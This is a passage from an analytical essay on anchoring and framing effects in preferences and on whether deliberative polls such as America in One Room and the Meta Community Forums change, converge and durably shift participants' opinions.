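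These results still leave people something to discover about their preferences. Students with high and low social security numbers ranked the noise about equally when they compared it with missing a bus or having a blood test. However, the effect also appeared in choices that didn't involve money. When people chose between an unpleasant drink and the noise, those who had first considered three minutes of noise were willing to endure 162 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 82 seconds for those who had first considered one minute.

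Later studies suggest that the original experiment exaggerated how much an arbitrary number matters. That experiment's most striking figures compare fifths of a class of 55, or about 11 people each. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. However, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found the effect again in three new experiments. When they combined five studies, the average correlation between the arbitrary number and what people would pay was 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the six products in the original experiment. At a correlation of 0.27, the number accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's answers.

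The evidence is less clear on when the effect disappears. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, reports reduced or no effects when the number is random or people have an incentive to answer well. But Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, describes a meta-analysis of 53 valuation studies in which financial incentives made no discernible difference. The evidence on experience is also mixed. Yoon and colleagues asked some students to recall what they had paid for similar products, and this didn't reduce the effect. But Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2024), in *It's education, not gender*, found that an arbitrary number influenced wage demands more among people with less education and less experience of the labour market. That fits Plott's view that experience helps, though people who have worked for longer may differ in other ways.

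### Which answer people stand by

In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman took a position between Plott's and Slovic's. He thought that people who give conflicting answers to two versions of a question sometimes know which answer is closer to their "true self".

In Kahneman's example, people said whether they would buy another ticket to a play if they had lost the first one, and whether they would buy a ticket if they had lost the same amount in cash. People who got the lost-ticket question first often refused to buy another, but changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those who got the cash question first usually said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman concluded that people trust the answer they give when they think about their money as a whole.

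In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme when the question describes the outcomes as lives saved, but choose the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths. Kahneman observed that people who discovered this conflict in their own answers were "dumbfounded", and felt that neither version revealed what they really preferred.

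On this account, reflection can reveal a settled preference about theatre tickets but reveals none about the disease. Both observations were informal, and Sugden was sceptical. He pointed out that people's opinions about which version of a question best expresses their true self might also depend on the context in which someone asks for them.

### Moral judgement after reflection

Professional philosophers are a useful test case because they spend years looking for irrelevant differences between examples. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups hypothetical moral cases in different orders. The cases raised questions such as whether harming someone is worse than letting them come to harm. The order affected all three groups' judgements by similar amounts.

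It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This resembles what happened with the noises. If a philosopher's verdict on the first case affects her verdict on the second, and she then looks for a principle that fits both, her final view may be coherent and still depend on which case she read first.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether reflection helps, using a version of the disease problem and the "trolley problem", which asks when it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. Some participants had to wait before answering, and the instructions encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The delay did not reduce the effects of order or wording, and philosophers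 were no less susceptible than other academics. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

*On Second Thought* (Markus Kneer and colleagues, 2021) examines whether reflection changes people's verdicts on philosophical cases. In five studies with more than 1,800 participants, people prompted to think carefully gave much the same answers as people who were not.

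One explanation is that people's first answers already expressed settled views. This can't fully explain Schwitzgebel and Cushman's cases, because a settled view should not depend on the order of the questions. Another possible explanation is that a few minutes' thought is too little to change anyone's mind. The philosophers' results weaken this explanation but don't refute it, since many of them had presumably thought about trolley problems for much longer than the experiment lasted. But thinking about a problem alone for years is different from having to answer someone who disagrees.

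### Frames and conversation

The political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested the effect of that kind of disagreement in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article about campaign finance reform that emphasised either free speech, which counts against limits on spending, or the influence of special interests, which counts in favour of them. Such an emphasis is called a *frame*. Some participants then gave their opinions without discussion. Others first talked in groups where everyone had read the same article, or in groups that included readers of both.

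The article people had read affected their opinions if they talked to no one or only to people who had read the same article. This effect disappeared in groups that mixed readers of different articles, so hearing a different perspective protected people from the frame, rather than conversation itself.

This result is encouraging for deliberative polls, in which people hear both sides. But it doesn't show that the participants in mixed groups reasoned better. If they had simply averaged their opinions, as in DeGroot's model, the difference in opinion between readers of different articles would have vanished too.

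When Druckman and Nelson questioned participants again about ten days later, the articles no longer made a noticeable difference. Perhaps people already had opinions about campaign finance, which the articles displaced only temporarily. An effect that lasts a few days can still decide the outcome of a vote held at the end of the session.

Dennis Chong and Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), studied opinions on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and that competition between frames changed their influence without eliminating it. A briefing that gives both sides equal space may therefore still favour the side whose case it presents more persuasively. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether the more persuasive case also gives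 better reasons.

The timing of messages also affects opinions. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of earlier messages had faded. People who processed the information more deliberately had more stable opinions, but order still affected them. They gave more weight to the earlier messages, much as people did with the first number in the experiments with noises.

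### Small stakes and unfamiliar choices

Most of these experiments involve a few dollars or an imaginary emergency. Ariely and colleagues multiplied their stakes by ten, but the stakes were still less than $10 for each noise. Someone deciding about an operation or a new job has much more reason to wait, ask for advice and look at the question in several ways. The experiments can't show whether those efforts would remove the effects, and results from outside the laboratory conflict. Yoon and colleagues cite field experiments with real payments in which arbitrary numbers had little or no effect, whereas Maniadis reports larger effects outside the laboratory than inside it.

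The experimenters also chose unfamiliar choices deliberately. Ariely and colleagues used noise because it has no market price that people could recall. Unfamiliar choices make it easier to detect when people construct a preference, but they don't show how often people do so on matters they have thought about for years. The New Haven deliberation suggests that familiarity matters, since discussion did more to organise people's preferences on the less publicised issue. Citizens' meetings often cover subjects that few participants have considered before, so results about unfamiliar choices may apply to those meetings better than the artificial tasks would suggest.

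## How opinions move in deliberative polls

Participants in deliberative polls have days rather than minutes to think about real policies, and their opinions usually change a good deal. It is harder to find out whether the changes bring people closer together, and whether they come from the arguments or from answering the same questions twice.

### Crime policy in Manchester

*Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports on the first deliberative poll, which was held in Manchester in 1994 and dealt with crime. The 301 participants' average answer changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. On five-point scales, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for suspects' right to silence rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Participants also learned relevant facts. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose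 from half to 80%.

Other averages hardly moved, although many individuals changed their answers. Average support for the death penalty went from 3.80 to 3.79, yet only 58% of participants gave the same answer both times. On ending the presumption of innocence, only 45% gave the same answer. Those whose answers changed may have changed their minds in opposite directions, or they may have had no settled view and answered differently by chance. The poll had no proper control group, so Luskin and colleagues could not measure how many answers would have changed without deliberation.

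On four of the five sets of opinion questions examined, participants who got all seven factual questions right at the end had moved further in the sample's general direction than those who got none right, by 7% to 10% of the scale. We would expect this if information drove the changes, but people who pay attention may also be readier to change their minds.

### America in One Room

A later poll tested whether deliberation can bring political opponents closer together. In September 2019, 526 registered voters gathered in Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room, and 523 completed it. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares the participants with a control group of 844. Participants stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout. They rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment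 and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the proposals as cases of extreme partisan polarisation. A proposal had to meet two conditions in the first survey:

1. At least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the scale, and at least 15% of Republicans chose the other.
2. In each party, most of those who took a position were on the same side as the party's most extreme members.

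They then counted a proposal as depolarised if the two parties' averages moved closer together or ended on the same side of the midpoint. They also recognised *one-sided* depolarisation, in which one party's average moves towards or past the midpoint while the other's does not move significantly towards it.

The rule about sides can count a widening gap as depolarisation. Suppose Democrats go from 6 to 9 on a proposal and Republicans go from 4 to 6. The gap has grown from 2 points to 3, but both parties now support the proposal. Counting shared support is sensible for judging whether a policy could pass, but it doesn't measure convergence.

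The rule affected only one of the significant results. Republicans moved from opposing to supporting rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that excluded China, while Democrats became more supportive. The gap between the parties shrank from 2.92 to 2.41, a change that was not statistically significant, but the proposal counted because both parties ended up in favour.

The parties moved significantly closer on 19 or 20 of the 26 proposals, depending on the comparison. The summary table of the 2021 paper gives both totals. The total of 19, which Bzdek reports in the newspaper column *Can deliberation save democracy?*, compares deliberators before and after the event. It consists of 18 proposals for which the detailed tables show a significantly narrower gap, plus the trade agreement. The total of 20, which also includes the trade agreement, compares the deliberators' changes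 with the controls' changes. It is the better figure because it allows for what would have happened without the event.

The summary is less reliable on how many proposals depolarised. It lists 21 with one-sided depolarisation and five with two-sided depolarisation, which would mean all 26 depolarised. But on taxing capital gains like wages, the Democrats' average went from 6.35 to 6.49 and the Republicans' from 4.61 to 4.58, so both parties moved slightly away from the midpoint. The gap between the parties also grew on the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in renewable energy and infrastructure, and on expanding oil and gas production. It narrowed at least a little on the other 23 proposals, although the paper's text says 22.

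The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that didn't meet the conditions for extreme polarisation. Across the whole agenda, deliberation brought them closer on about half the proposals.

### The largest shifts

The biggest change among Democrats was on a proposal for the government to give every newborn a savings bond, which would pay for education or other essentials at 18. Their support fell from 62% to 21%. The biggest change among Republicans was on forcing undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return legally. Their support fell from 79% to 40%. Republican support for the trade agreement also changed by 39 percentage points, rising from 23% to 62%, but the change on the 0 to 10 scale was smaller.

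| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |
| Minimum wage of $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
| Forced return of undocumented immigrants | 3.3 | 2.44 | 7.9 | 5.32 |
| Fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
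| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 | 1.84 | 7.52 | 5.72 |
| Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.94 | 3.5 | 2.96 |

On 19 of the 26 proposals, the Republican and Democratic averages moved in the same direction, and on none did both move significantly towards each other. The gap usually narrowed because one party moved further than the other in the same direction, or because only one party moved. Republicans liked the savings bond even less after the weekend, for example, but Democrats' support for it fell much more.

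Learning the same facts could produce this pattern, because those facts could give members of either party a reason to move the same way. According to Bzdek, Fishkin attributes the shifts to Republicans hearing that undocumented immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and commit relatively few crimes, and to Democrats coming to appreciate what the savings bonds would cost. Simple averaging of opinions, as in DeGroot's model, would not produce this pattern, because it would pull the two parties towards each other.

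A slanted booklet or panel could also push both parties in one direction. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing materials, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests that the moderators did not steer the discussion, but participants may not notice what a booklet leaves out. A simple partisan slant is unlikely, since opinion became more favourable to immigrants and less favourable to several expensive Democratic programmes. A different slant on each subject remains possible, because every group had the same materials.

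Fishkin and colleagues also looked at party members who began at 0 or 10. On all 26 proposals, these members moved towards the middle on average, and Democrats who had given the savings bond a 10 finished at an average of 4.56. People at the end of a scale can only move towards the middle, so the comparison with the control group matters more here than elsewhere. On every proposal, the two parties' most extreme members moved significantly closer together than their counterparts in the control group.

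Feelings between the parties improved too. On a *feeling thermometer*, where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. All these figures come from the end of the weekend, and some of the effects later faded.

### People converge without deliberating

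Fishkin and colleagues measured convergence by the gap between the parties. The evidence is less encouraging when convergence is measured by the variance of everybody's answers. Goyal and colleagues analysed the Meta Community Forums, two online deliberative polls run in collaboration with the technology company Meta. The 2022 forum covered bullying and harassment in virtual spaces and included 32 countries, while the 2023 forum was about generative AI and included four. In both, the organisers randomly assigned people to deliberate or only to answer the surveys.

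| | 2022, deliberators | 2022, controls | 2023, deliberators | 2023, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed both surveys | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Opinion questions | 71 | 71 | 44 | 44 |
| Median rank correlation (τ) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

The controls converged on nearly every question, perhaps because the first survey made them less inclined to choose an extreme answer the second time. Their answers may also have become less erratic. If each answer is a person's view plus some random error, then

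variance of answers = variance of views + variance of errors,

as long as the errors are unrelated to the views. Errors of the same size in both surveys would leave the total unchanged, so either the controls' views came closer together or their errors got smaller. Neither would be an effect of deliberation.

In 2022, the variance fell on 61% of questions among the deliberators, but a typical question lost more of its variance among the controls. Goyal and colleagues compared the two groups question by question and found a median difference of 4 percentage points. In 2023, the difference was 1.7 points in the other direction. So deliberation itself left more disagreement than there would otherwise have been in the 2022 forum, and slightly less in the 2023 one.

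The changes behind these medians varied widely between questions. In 2022 the changes in variance had a standard deviation of 10.1% among deliberators, compared with 3.4% among controls. Discussion apparently moved people's opinions closer together on some questions and further apart on others. A claim that a poll produced convergence therefore needs a control group and should specify the question. The evidence from America in One Room is fairly strong because its controls answered both surveys and changed little.

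### Reconsideration or noise

The rank correlation was lower among deliberators than among controls on 97% of questions in 2022 and on 93% in 2023. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign of reconsideration, but the deliberators' second answers may just have been noisier, perhaps because they were tired after up to four sessions.

Comparing variances partly tests whether deliberation merely added random error to people's second answers. If it did, the deliberators' variance should have ended up higher than the controls' on most questions. That roughly happened in 2022, but in 2023 the deliberators' variance fell slightly further than the controls', even though their rank correlation was lower than the controls' by about as much as in 2022. Extra error could explain both forums only if something else made people's views more alike in 2023.

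Carelessness need not increase the variance, though. If some participants answer at random but pick each number as often as everyone else does, the spread of answers stays the same and the rank correlation falls roughly in proportion to the share of careless participants. The deliberators' rank correlation was 16% lower than the controls' in 2022 and 15% lower in 2023, so about one careless deliberator in six, on top of any carelessness in the control group, would be enough to explain the difference. The published figures don't rule out that share, although it seems high.

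Goyal and colleagues also found that people with extreme first answers moved inwards slightly more if they had deliberated. They call this *stance softening*, and measure it by the correlation between a person's first answer and her change of answer, with the sign reversed. Unfortunately it can't help to decide between the two explanations. When the variance is the same in both surveys, the measure equals

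√((1 − r)/2),

where r is the ordinary correlation between first and second answers. Anything that makes the second answers a worse match for the first will raise it, whether that is a good argument or a wandering mind. Entirely random answers would score 0.71. The medians were 0.591 for deliberators and 0.582 for controls in 2022, and 0.564 and 0.526 in 2023.

The "no opinion" option could also account for some of the extra mixing among deliberators. In 2022, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among deliberators but only from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls, which suggests that deliberation helped people form views. The rank correlation covers only people who gave a number both times. A control with a weak opinion might give a number at first and then drop out of the calculation by choosing "no opinion", while a deliberator with an equally weak opinion might give a number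 again and stay in.

The mixing may reflect conformity even if it is not noise. Goyal and colleagues calculate the rank correlation over all participants, who met in hundreds of separate rooms. Suppose one room contains two people at 1 and 7, and another contains two people at 3 and 9. If each pair settles on its own average, the first room ends at 4 and the second at 6. The person who started at 7 is now below the person who started at 3, although all four people only conformed to their companions. Such mixing would indicate path dependence, because people's final opinions would depend on which room they joined.

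If participants conformed strongly to others in their rooms, the variance of the whole sample would also fall. In 2022 the variance fell less among deliberators than among controls, so conformity is unlikely to be the main explanation for that year. It is more plausible for 2023.

Transcripts from a third event suggest that opinions followed what people said in their rooms, which would not happen if the changes were pure noise, but that event had no control group. A better test would be to question the deliberators again a few days later. Their second and third answers should agree more closely than the controls' do if they had reached considered views, and less closely if their answers had just become noisier. Goyal and colleagues report no such survey, so the evidence that the extra mixing reflects reconsideration is still weak.

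### What small groups do to opinions

*Deliberative Distortions* measures how often small groups show the three patterns that social pressure alone could produce. The data come from 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gives 2,601 group-issue pairs. "Advantaged" means male, better educated or richer, and the researchers examined these characteristics separately and together.

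| Pattern | Share of group-issue pairs | Average size on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' opinions became more alike | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Group average moved towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | Average moved 0.022 the other way |
| Group average moved towards the advantaged members' initial average | 44.7% to 48.5% | From 0.015 away to 0.008 towards |

The reasoning is that social pressure should push all three shares well above half, whereas there is no obvious reason why weighing the arguments would. The shares are close to half and the average effects are tiny, even though participants did change their opinions, by an average of 0.203 on the same scale. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged usually moved slightly further.

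These results are strong evidence against the idea that small groups always make people more extreme or follow their most privileged members. They are weaker evidence that participants weighed the arguments, because the overall share can be near half even when nearly all groups behave the same way on a particular issue. In Manchester, across 20 groups and five sets of questions, the group average moved further towards its own side in 46% of cases. But this happened in all 20 groups on the social causes of crime and in none on policing. The groups were moving with the whole sample, which became more concerned about social causes and less enthusiastic about policing.

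In Manchester, who participants were grouped with seems to have mattered less than what all the groups had in common, so reshuffling the groups would probably have produced similar changes on those two subjects. But all the groups had the same booklet and speakers, so we can't tell from this evidence how far a different booklet would have moved participants.

*Deliberative Distortions* also does not compare its main results with controls, and the controls in the Meta forums converged without meeting anybody. Their variance typically fell by about 6% or 7%, which means their standard deviation fell by roughly 3%. A 3% fall from 0.245, a middling standard deviation that the paper uses as an example, would be about 0.008. If people in the paper's polls reacted to a second survey in the same way, answering the questions twice might account for more than half of the average fall of 0.013 in standard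 deviation.

The slight movement away from the extremes may have a similar explanation. A group's first average depends partly on chance, because some members answer carelessly or haven't made up their minds. Groups that happen to score high or low at first will tend to score closer to the middle later, so some would look more moderate in the second survey even if they hadn't deliberated.

The rates may not apply to other kinds of meeting. Moderators in deliberative polls discourage even a show of hands, while other designs ask members to agree on a decision. The paper acknowledges that these designs sometimes produce much stronger distortions.

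### Who turns up

All these results come from people who agreed to take part. In Manchester, researchers interviewed 869 people and invited them to the event, and about a third came. Luskin and colleagues compared attendees with those who stayed away on 102 items and found significant differences on 14, most of them small. The clearest difference was in knowledge. On five of the eight factual questions, attendees were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer.

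Luskin and colleagues argue that having well-informed participants would make the event look less effective than it was, because they had less left to learn. Later in the same article, though, they argue that people who already know the most also learn the most. If that is right, and learning changes opinions, those who came may have changed their opinions more than the others would have.

The possible error is large. Average support for sending more offenders to prison fell by 0.49 points among the 301 who came. Suppose the other 568 had started from the same average but would not have changed at all. The average change among everyone interviewed would then have been

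0.49 × 301/869 = 0.17 points.

Nonparticipants might have changed their opinions as much as participants did, or more, if they had deliberated. A close match between the two groups' initial opinions can't show how much nonparticipants would have changed, because two people who give the same answer at first can differ in how readily they change it.

According to *Deliberative Distortions*, organisers of deliberative polls have particular trouble attracting men, young people, the less educated, the socially marginal and those least interested in the subject. Payment and repeated calls reduce these biases but don't remove them. America in One Room also left out anyone who wasn't registered to vote, which excluded all undocumented immigrants, even though participants' opinions about them changed more than on almost any other subject.

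A control group can show how much an event changed the people who came, but not how the people who refused would have reacted. Even the estimate for those who came may be biased. In the Meta forums, random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but the analysis covers only people who completed both surveys. Deliberators had to sit through discussions before the second survey, while controls only had to answer some questions. If people who found the discussions tedious or unpleasant dropped out, the remaining deliberators may have been unusually willing to reconsider. People who would have disliked the discussions had no such reason to leave the control group.

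## Whether opinion changes last after deliberation

Participants in a deliberative poll usually fill in the second questionnaire just before they go home, when the arguments are still fresh and everyone around them has also been reconsidering their views. To find out how long the changes last, the organisers of America in One Room, the 2019 gathering of American voters in Dallas, surveyed the participants and the control group again over the following year. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that policy opinions had largely returned to their earlier positions within ten months, but that participants differed from the control group in how they voted and how closely they followed politics.

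### America in One Room after ten months

The study had five surveys:

1. Before the weekend, in September 2019.
2. At the end of the weekend.
3. In July 2020, before the party conventions.
4. In late September and October 2020, shortly before the presidential election.
5. In the weeks after the election.

Only the first three asked about policies. Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's answers on the 26 most polarised proposals to get a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They first reversed the answers on proposals popular with Democrats, so that an 8 counted as a 2.

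The share of a shift that remained is

(later score − first score) / (score just after − first score).

| Policy area | Before | Just after | Ten months later | Weekend change | Change after ten months | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | −1.17 | −0.34 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | −1.00 | −0.16 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | +0.53 | +0.07 | 13% |
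| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | −0.23 | −0.22 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | −0.13 | +0.07 | None |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | −0.27 | −0.09 | 33% |

(The changes cover people who answered both surveys, so they don't always match the averages exactly.)

The three largest shifts mostly disappeared. Almost all of the shift on health remained, but it was small to begin with. Both health changes have a standard error of about 0.07, so the true share that remained could easily be half or well over 100%. The overall score also understates how much opinion moved, because a shift to the right on the economy partly offset shifts to the left on everything else.

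Convergence also faded. Over the weekend, participants who began with more conservative scores moved left and those with more liberal scores moved right, but by July both groups had moved much of the way back. Feelings towards the other party warmed and then cooled in a similar way. Fishkin and colleagues point out that participants had returned to an unusually bitter election campaign.

The shares in the table don't account for changes in the control group. Correcting them would mean subtracting the controls' change over the same period from both the numerator and the denominator. If the controls' immigration score had stayed the same over the weekend but fallen by 0.20 by July, the share due to the event would be (0.34 − 0.20)/1.17, or 12%, instead of 29%. Fishkin and colleagues compared the two groups and concluded that the long-term effects on policy opinions "appear to wash out". A slight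 drift among the controls could explain the overall change of 0.09, but it would take a larger drift to explain the fall of 0.34 on immigration.

### Effects on voting and engagement

A month before the election, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a 28.2-point lead for Biden. His lead in the control group was 3.8 points, 44.6% to 40.8%.

Part of that difference existed before the weekend. Participants had started about a third of a point further left than the controls on the policy score, and they were better educated. To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues built a model that predicted votes from the controls' initial characteristics, then applied it to the participants. Its predictions were close for most participants, but it underestimated Biden's support among those who had started between 3 and 5 on the policy score. The pandemic doesn't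 seem to explain this, since participants and controls with similar initial policy scores judged the government's response similarly.

Fishkin and colleagues also estimated that the change in policy opinions over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 5 points among people who had started in the middle. This is much less than the raw 15-point difference in Biden's support. The estimate assumes that nothing unmeasured both moved people left over the weekend and made them favour Biden. That assumption would fail if, for example, some participants were already tiring of Trump when they arrived.

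Participants also became more engaged. They were more likely than controls to follow the campaign closely and to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. By July 2020 they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not improved on this at the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it later. Fishkin and colleagues call the combination a "civic awakening" and link its parts to increases of 1 to 2.5 percentage points in the probability of intending to vote. They got essentially the same results when they repeated the analysis with official voting records.

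*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues) found something similar after a 2021 online poll on climate and energy, with 962 deliberators and 661 controls. A year later, deliberators who considered climate important to their vote were much more likely than other deliberators to want a Democratic Congress. Among controls, the importance of climate made almost no difference. There was no such contrast on crime, which the event had not covered. However, people rated the importance of climate long after the event, and the event may have changed who rated it highly, so the groups compared may not be similar. The study also gives no policy score for the later survey, so it doesn't show how much of the change in climate opinions remained.

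Deliberation may therefore change people's behaviour for longer than it changes their policy opinions, which matters to anyone who wants more engaged citizens.

### Other follow-up surveys

In June 2008, 108 residents of Hungary's Kaposvár district spent a weekend discussing unemployment, the economy and the European Union. *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event* (Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer, 2015) compares the 90 who also answered a survey in August 2009 with a control group of 96 people who had been interested in the event but had not come. Opinions changed significantly after the weekend on about half of the 20 questions, but Lengyel and colleagues attribute a lasting change to the event on only two.

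One lasting effect was on the share of tax revenue that participants thought the EU should distribute. They raised it from 10% to 23% over the weekend and still put it at 19% a year later, while the controls stayed at about 15%. The other was on support for an open market. The participants' average had returned roughly to where it started, but this counts as a lasting effect because the controls had become more hostile to open markets. Comparing participants with a control group can therefore reveal effects that we would miss by measuring only how much of the initial change remains, and rule out effects that this measure wrongly suggests. But with 20 questions and a lenient 10% threshold for significance, we would expect about two positive results by chance. The result on EU taxes easily met that threshold, but the one on open markets was less clear.

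Lengyel and colleagues also added up how far each person's answers had moved over the year, in either direction. Participants' answers had not moved significantly more than the controls', so a lot of the change in individual answers would probably have happened without the event.

*Canada.* Opinion changes lasted better after a much longer process in Edmonton, where a citizens' panel spent 42 hours over six Saturdays in late 2012 discussing energy and climate policy. Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018), in *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, surveyed the panel before, at the end and six months later, getting 40 to 49 answers to each question. Average support for two of the five policies had fallen by the end of the panel, and was slightly lower still six months later.

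The only comparison was with a public poll taken at the time of the last survey. By then, panellists' support for the two policies had fallen since the start and was close to the public's. People who volunteer for a climate panel may be unusually keen on climate policies when they sign up, and some of that enthusiasm might have worn off anyway. Without an earlier poll, we also can't tell whether the rest of Edmonton was becoming less keen.

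*America in One Room: Democratic Reform*, a summary by the organisers at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, covers a later online event on US electoral reform with over 500 deliberators and a control group. Support for returning the vote to people with felony convictions on their release from prison rose from 50% before the event to 65% just after it, then fell to 58% three months later. Among Republicans, it rose from 35% to 57%, then fell to 48%. The lab states that all the changes in policy opinion it reports were still significant after three months, relative to changes in the control group.

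| Event and question | Before | Just after | Later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hungary, 14 months later** | | | | |
| Government must provide jobs for everyone | 38% | 17% | 43% | None |
| Benefits for everyone in need | 53% | 80% | 59% | 22% |
| Share of tax for the EU to distribute | 10% | 23% | 19% | 69% |
| **Canada, six months later (scale of 1 to 4)** | | | | |
| Energy-efficient travel | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.22 | 125% |
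| Renewable energy | 3.69 | 3.40 | 3.37 | 110% |
| **US electoral reform, three months later** | | | | |
| Votes for people with felony convictions | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Against letting parties challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Random audits of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |

The events behind these figures differed in subject, length and political surroundings as well as in the time before follow-up, so the figures do not reliably show that opinion changes fade a little more each month. The Edmonton panel kept more of its changes after six months than the American deliberators did after three. The American figures are also probably too favourable, because the lab's summary lists proposals on which a significant change had survived, and the average share of change remaining on those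 proposals will be higher than on the whole questionnaire.

The newest evidence is thin. In July 2024, over 400 first-time voters took part in America in One Room: The Youth Vote, and the organisers surveyed them again before and after that year's election. Siu's conference abstract, *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, reports "some persistent opinion changes", including stronger commitment to bipartisan energy policies, but gives no figures.

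### What it means when an opinion fades

Fishkin and colleagues argue that even if every opinion reverted within a year, this would matter little for public consultation, because the later answers would not weaken the earlier recommendation. A deliberative poll is meant to measure what a sample of the public thinks while the issues are fresh and people have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, people forget, return to their usual friends and media, and hear new and often one-sided accounts of the issues. Fishkin and colleagues do accept that fading opinion changes are a problem for anyone who hopes to make society as a whole more deliberative.

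We treat some other judgements in the same way. A juror who has forgotten most of the evidence a year after a trial might give a different verdict, but that is no reason to distrust her first one, because she was in a better position to judge when she had just heard the witnesses.

A critic can answer that a juror decides what someone else did, whereas a policy preference is partly about what a person is prepared to live with. Suppose a woman leaves a weekend event in favour of a higher petrol tax. Ten months later she can still explain the case for it, but she opposes it again because the arguments matter less to her on her drive to work than they did in the conference hotel. Her support seems to have depended on the setting, so the opinion she holds for the rest of the year is a better guide to what she prefers than the one she held that weekend.

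If a participant's opinion changes back after deliberation, we need to know why before concluding that her ordinary opinion is more her own. She might have gone back to it because she saw a hundred misleading advertisements about petrol prices. An opinion can also last for decades without deserving much weight, like the village girl's lack of interest in university.

The voting results give the critic some support. The participants' votes matched their policy scores more closely than the controls' votes did. This difference was smallest for the scores from the end of the weekend and largest for those from July, when opinions had mostly gone back. Perhaps people acted on the later opinions because those were really theirs. But July was also closer to the election, and the differences between the surveys are small compared with their margins of error.

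How much fading matters also depends on what the opinion is for. A council that has to choose a bypass route next week can reasonably follow the advice of people who have just studied the maps. But Edmonton's council passed its energy strategy in 2015, more than two years after the panel finished. If the panellists had changed their minds by then, councillors would have been citing advice the panellists no longer supported. And anyone who treats people's opinions at the end of a deliberative weekend as an estimate of what they would want with full information needs to explain why those opinions are a better estimate than the ones they hold months later.

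### Forgetting, social pressure and new events

Opinions may revert after deliberation for at least three reasons, which have different implications for this dispute. If people forget the arguments, their opinion at the end of the event was better informed, and Fishkin and colleagues' defence works well. If the cause is social pressure, people may have gone along with the mood of the event and recovered afterwards, in which case the critic is right, or they may have given in to their friends when they got home. If new events changed their minds, their opinion at the end of the event may have been sound at the time but is now out of date.

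Existing surveys give a few hints. In Hungary, participants still knew more about matters such as the rules on benefits a year later, but most of their opinion changes had gone. Forgetting facts therefore doesn't fully explain the loss, though participants may have forgotten the arguments that made those facts important. Hungary also went through a financial crisis between the surveys. The share of participants who opposed encouraging foreign investment fell from 24% to 13% over the weekend, then rose to 38%. Forgetting could explain a return to 24% but not a rise beyond it, so Lengyel and colleagues reasonably suggest the crisis as one possible cause.

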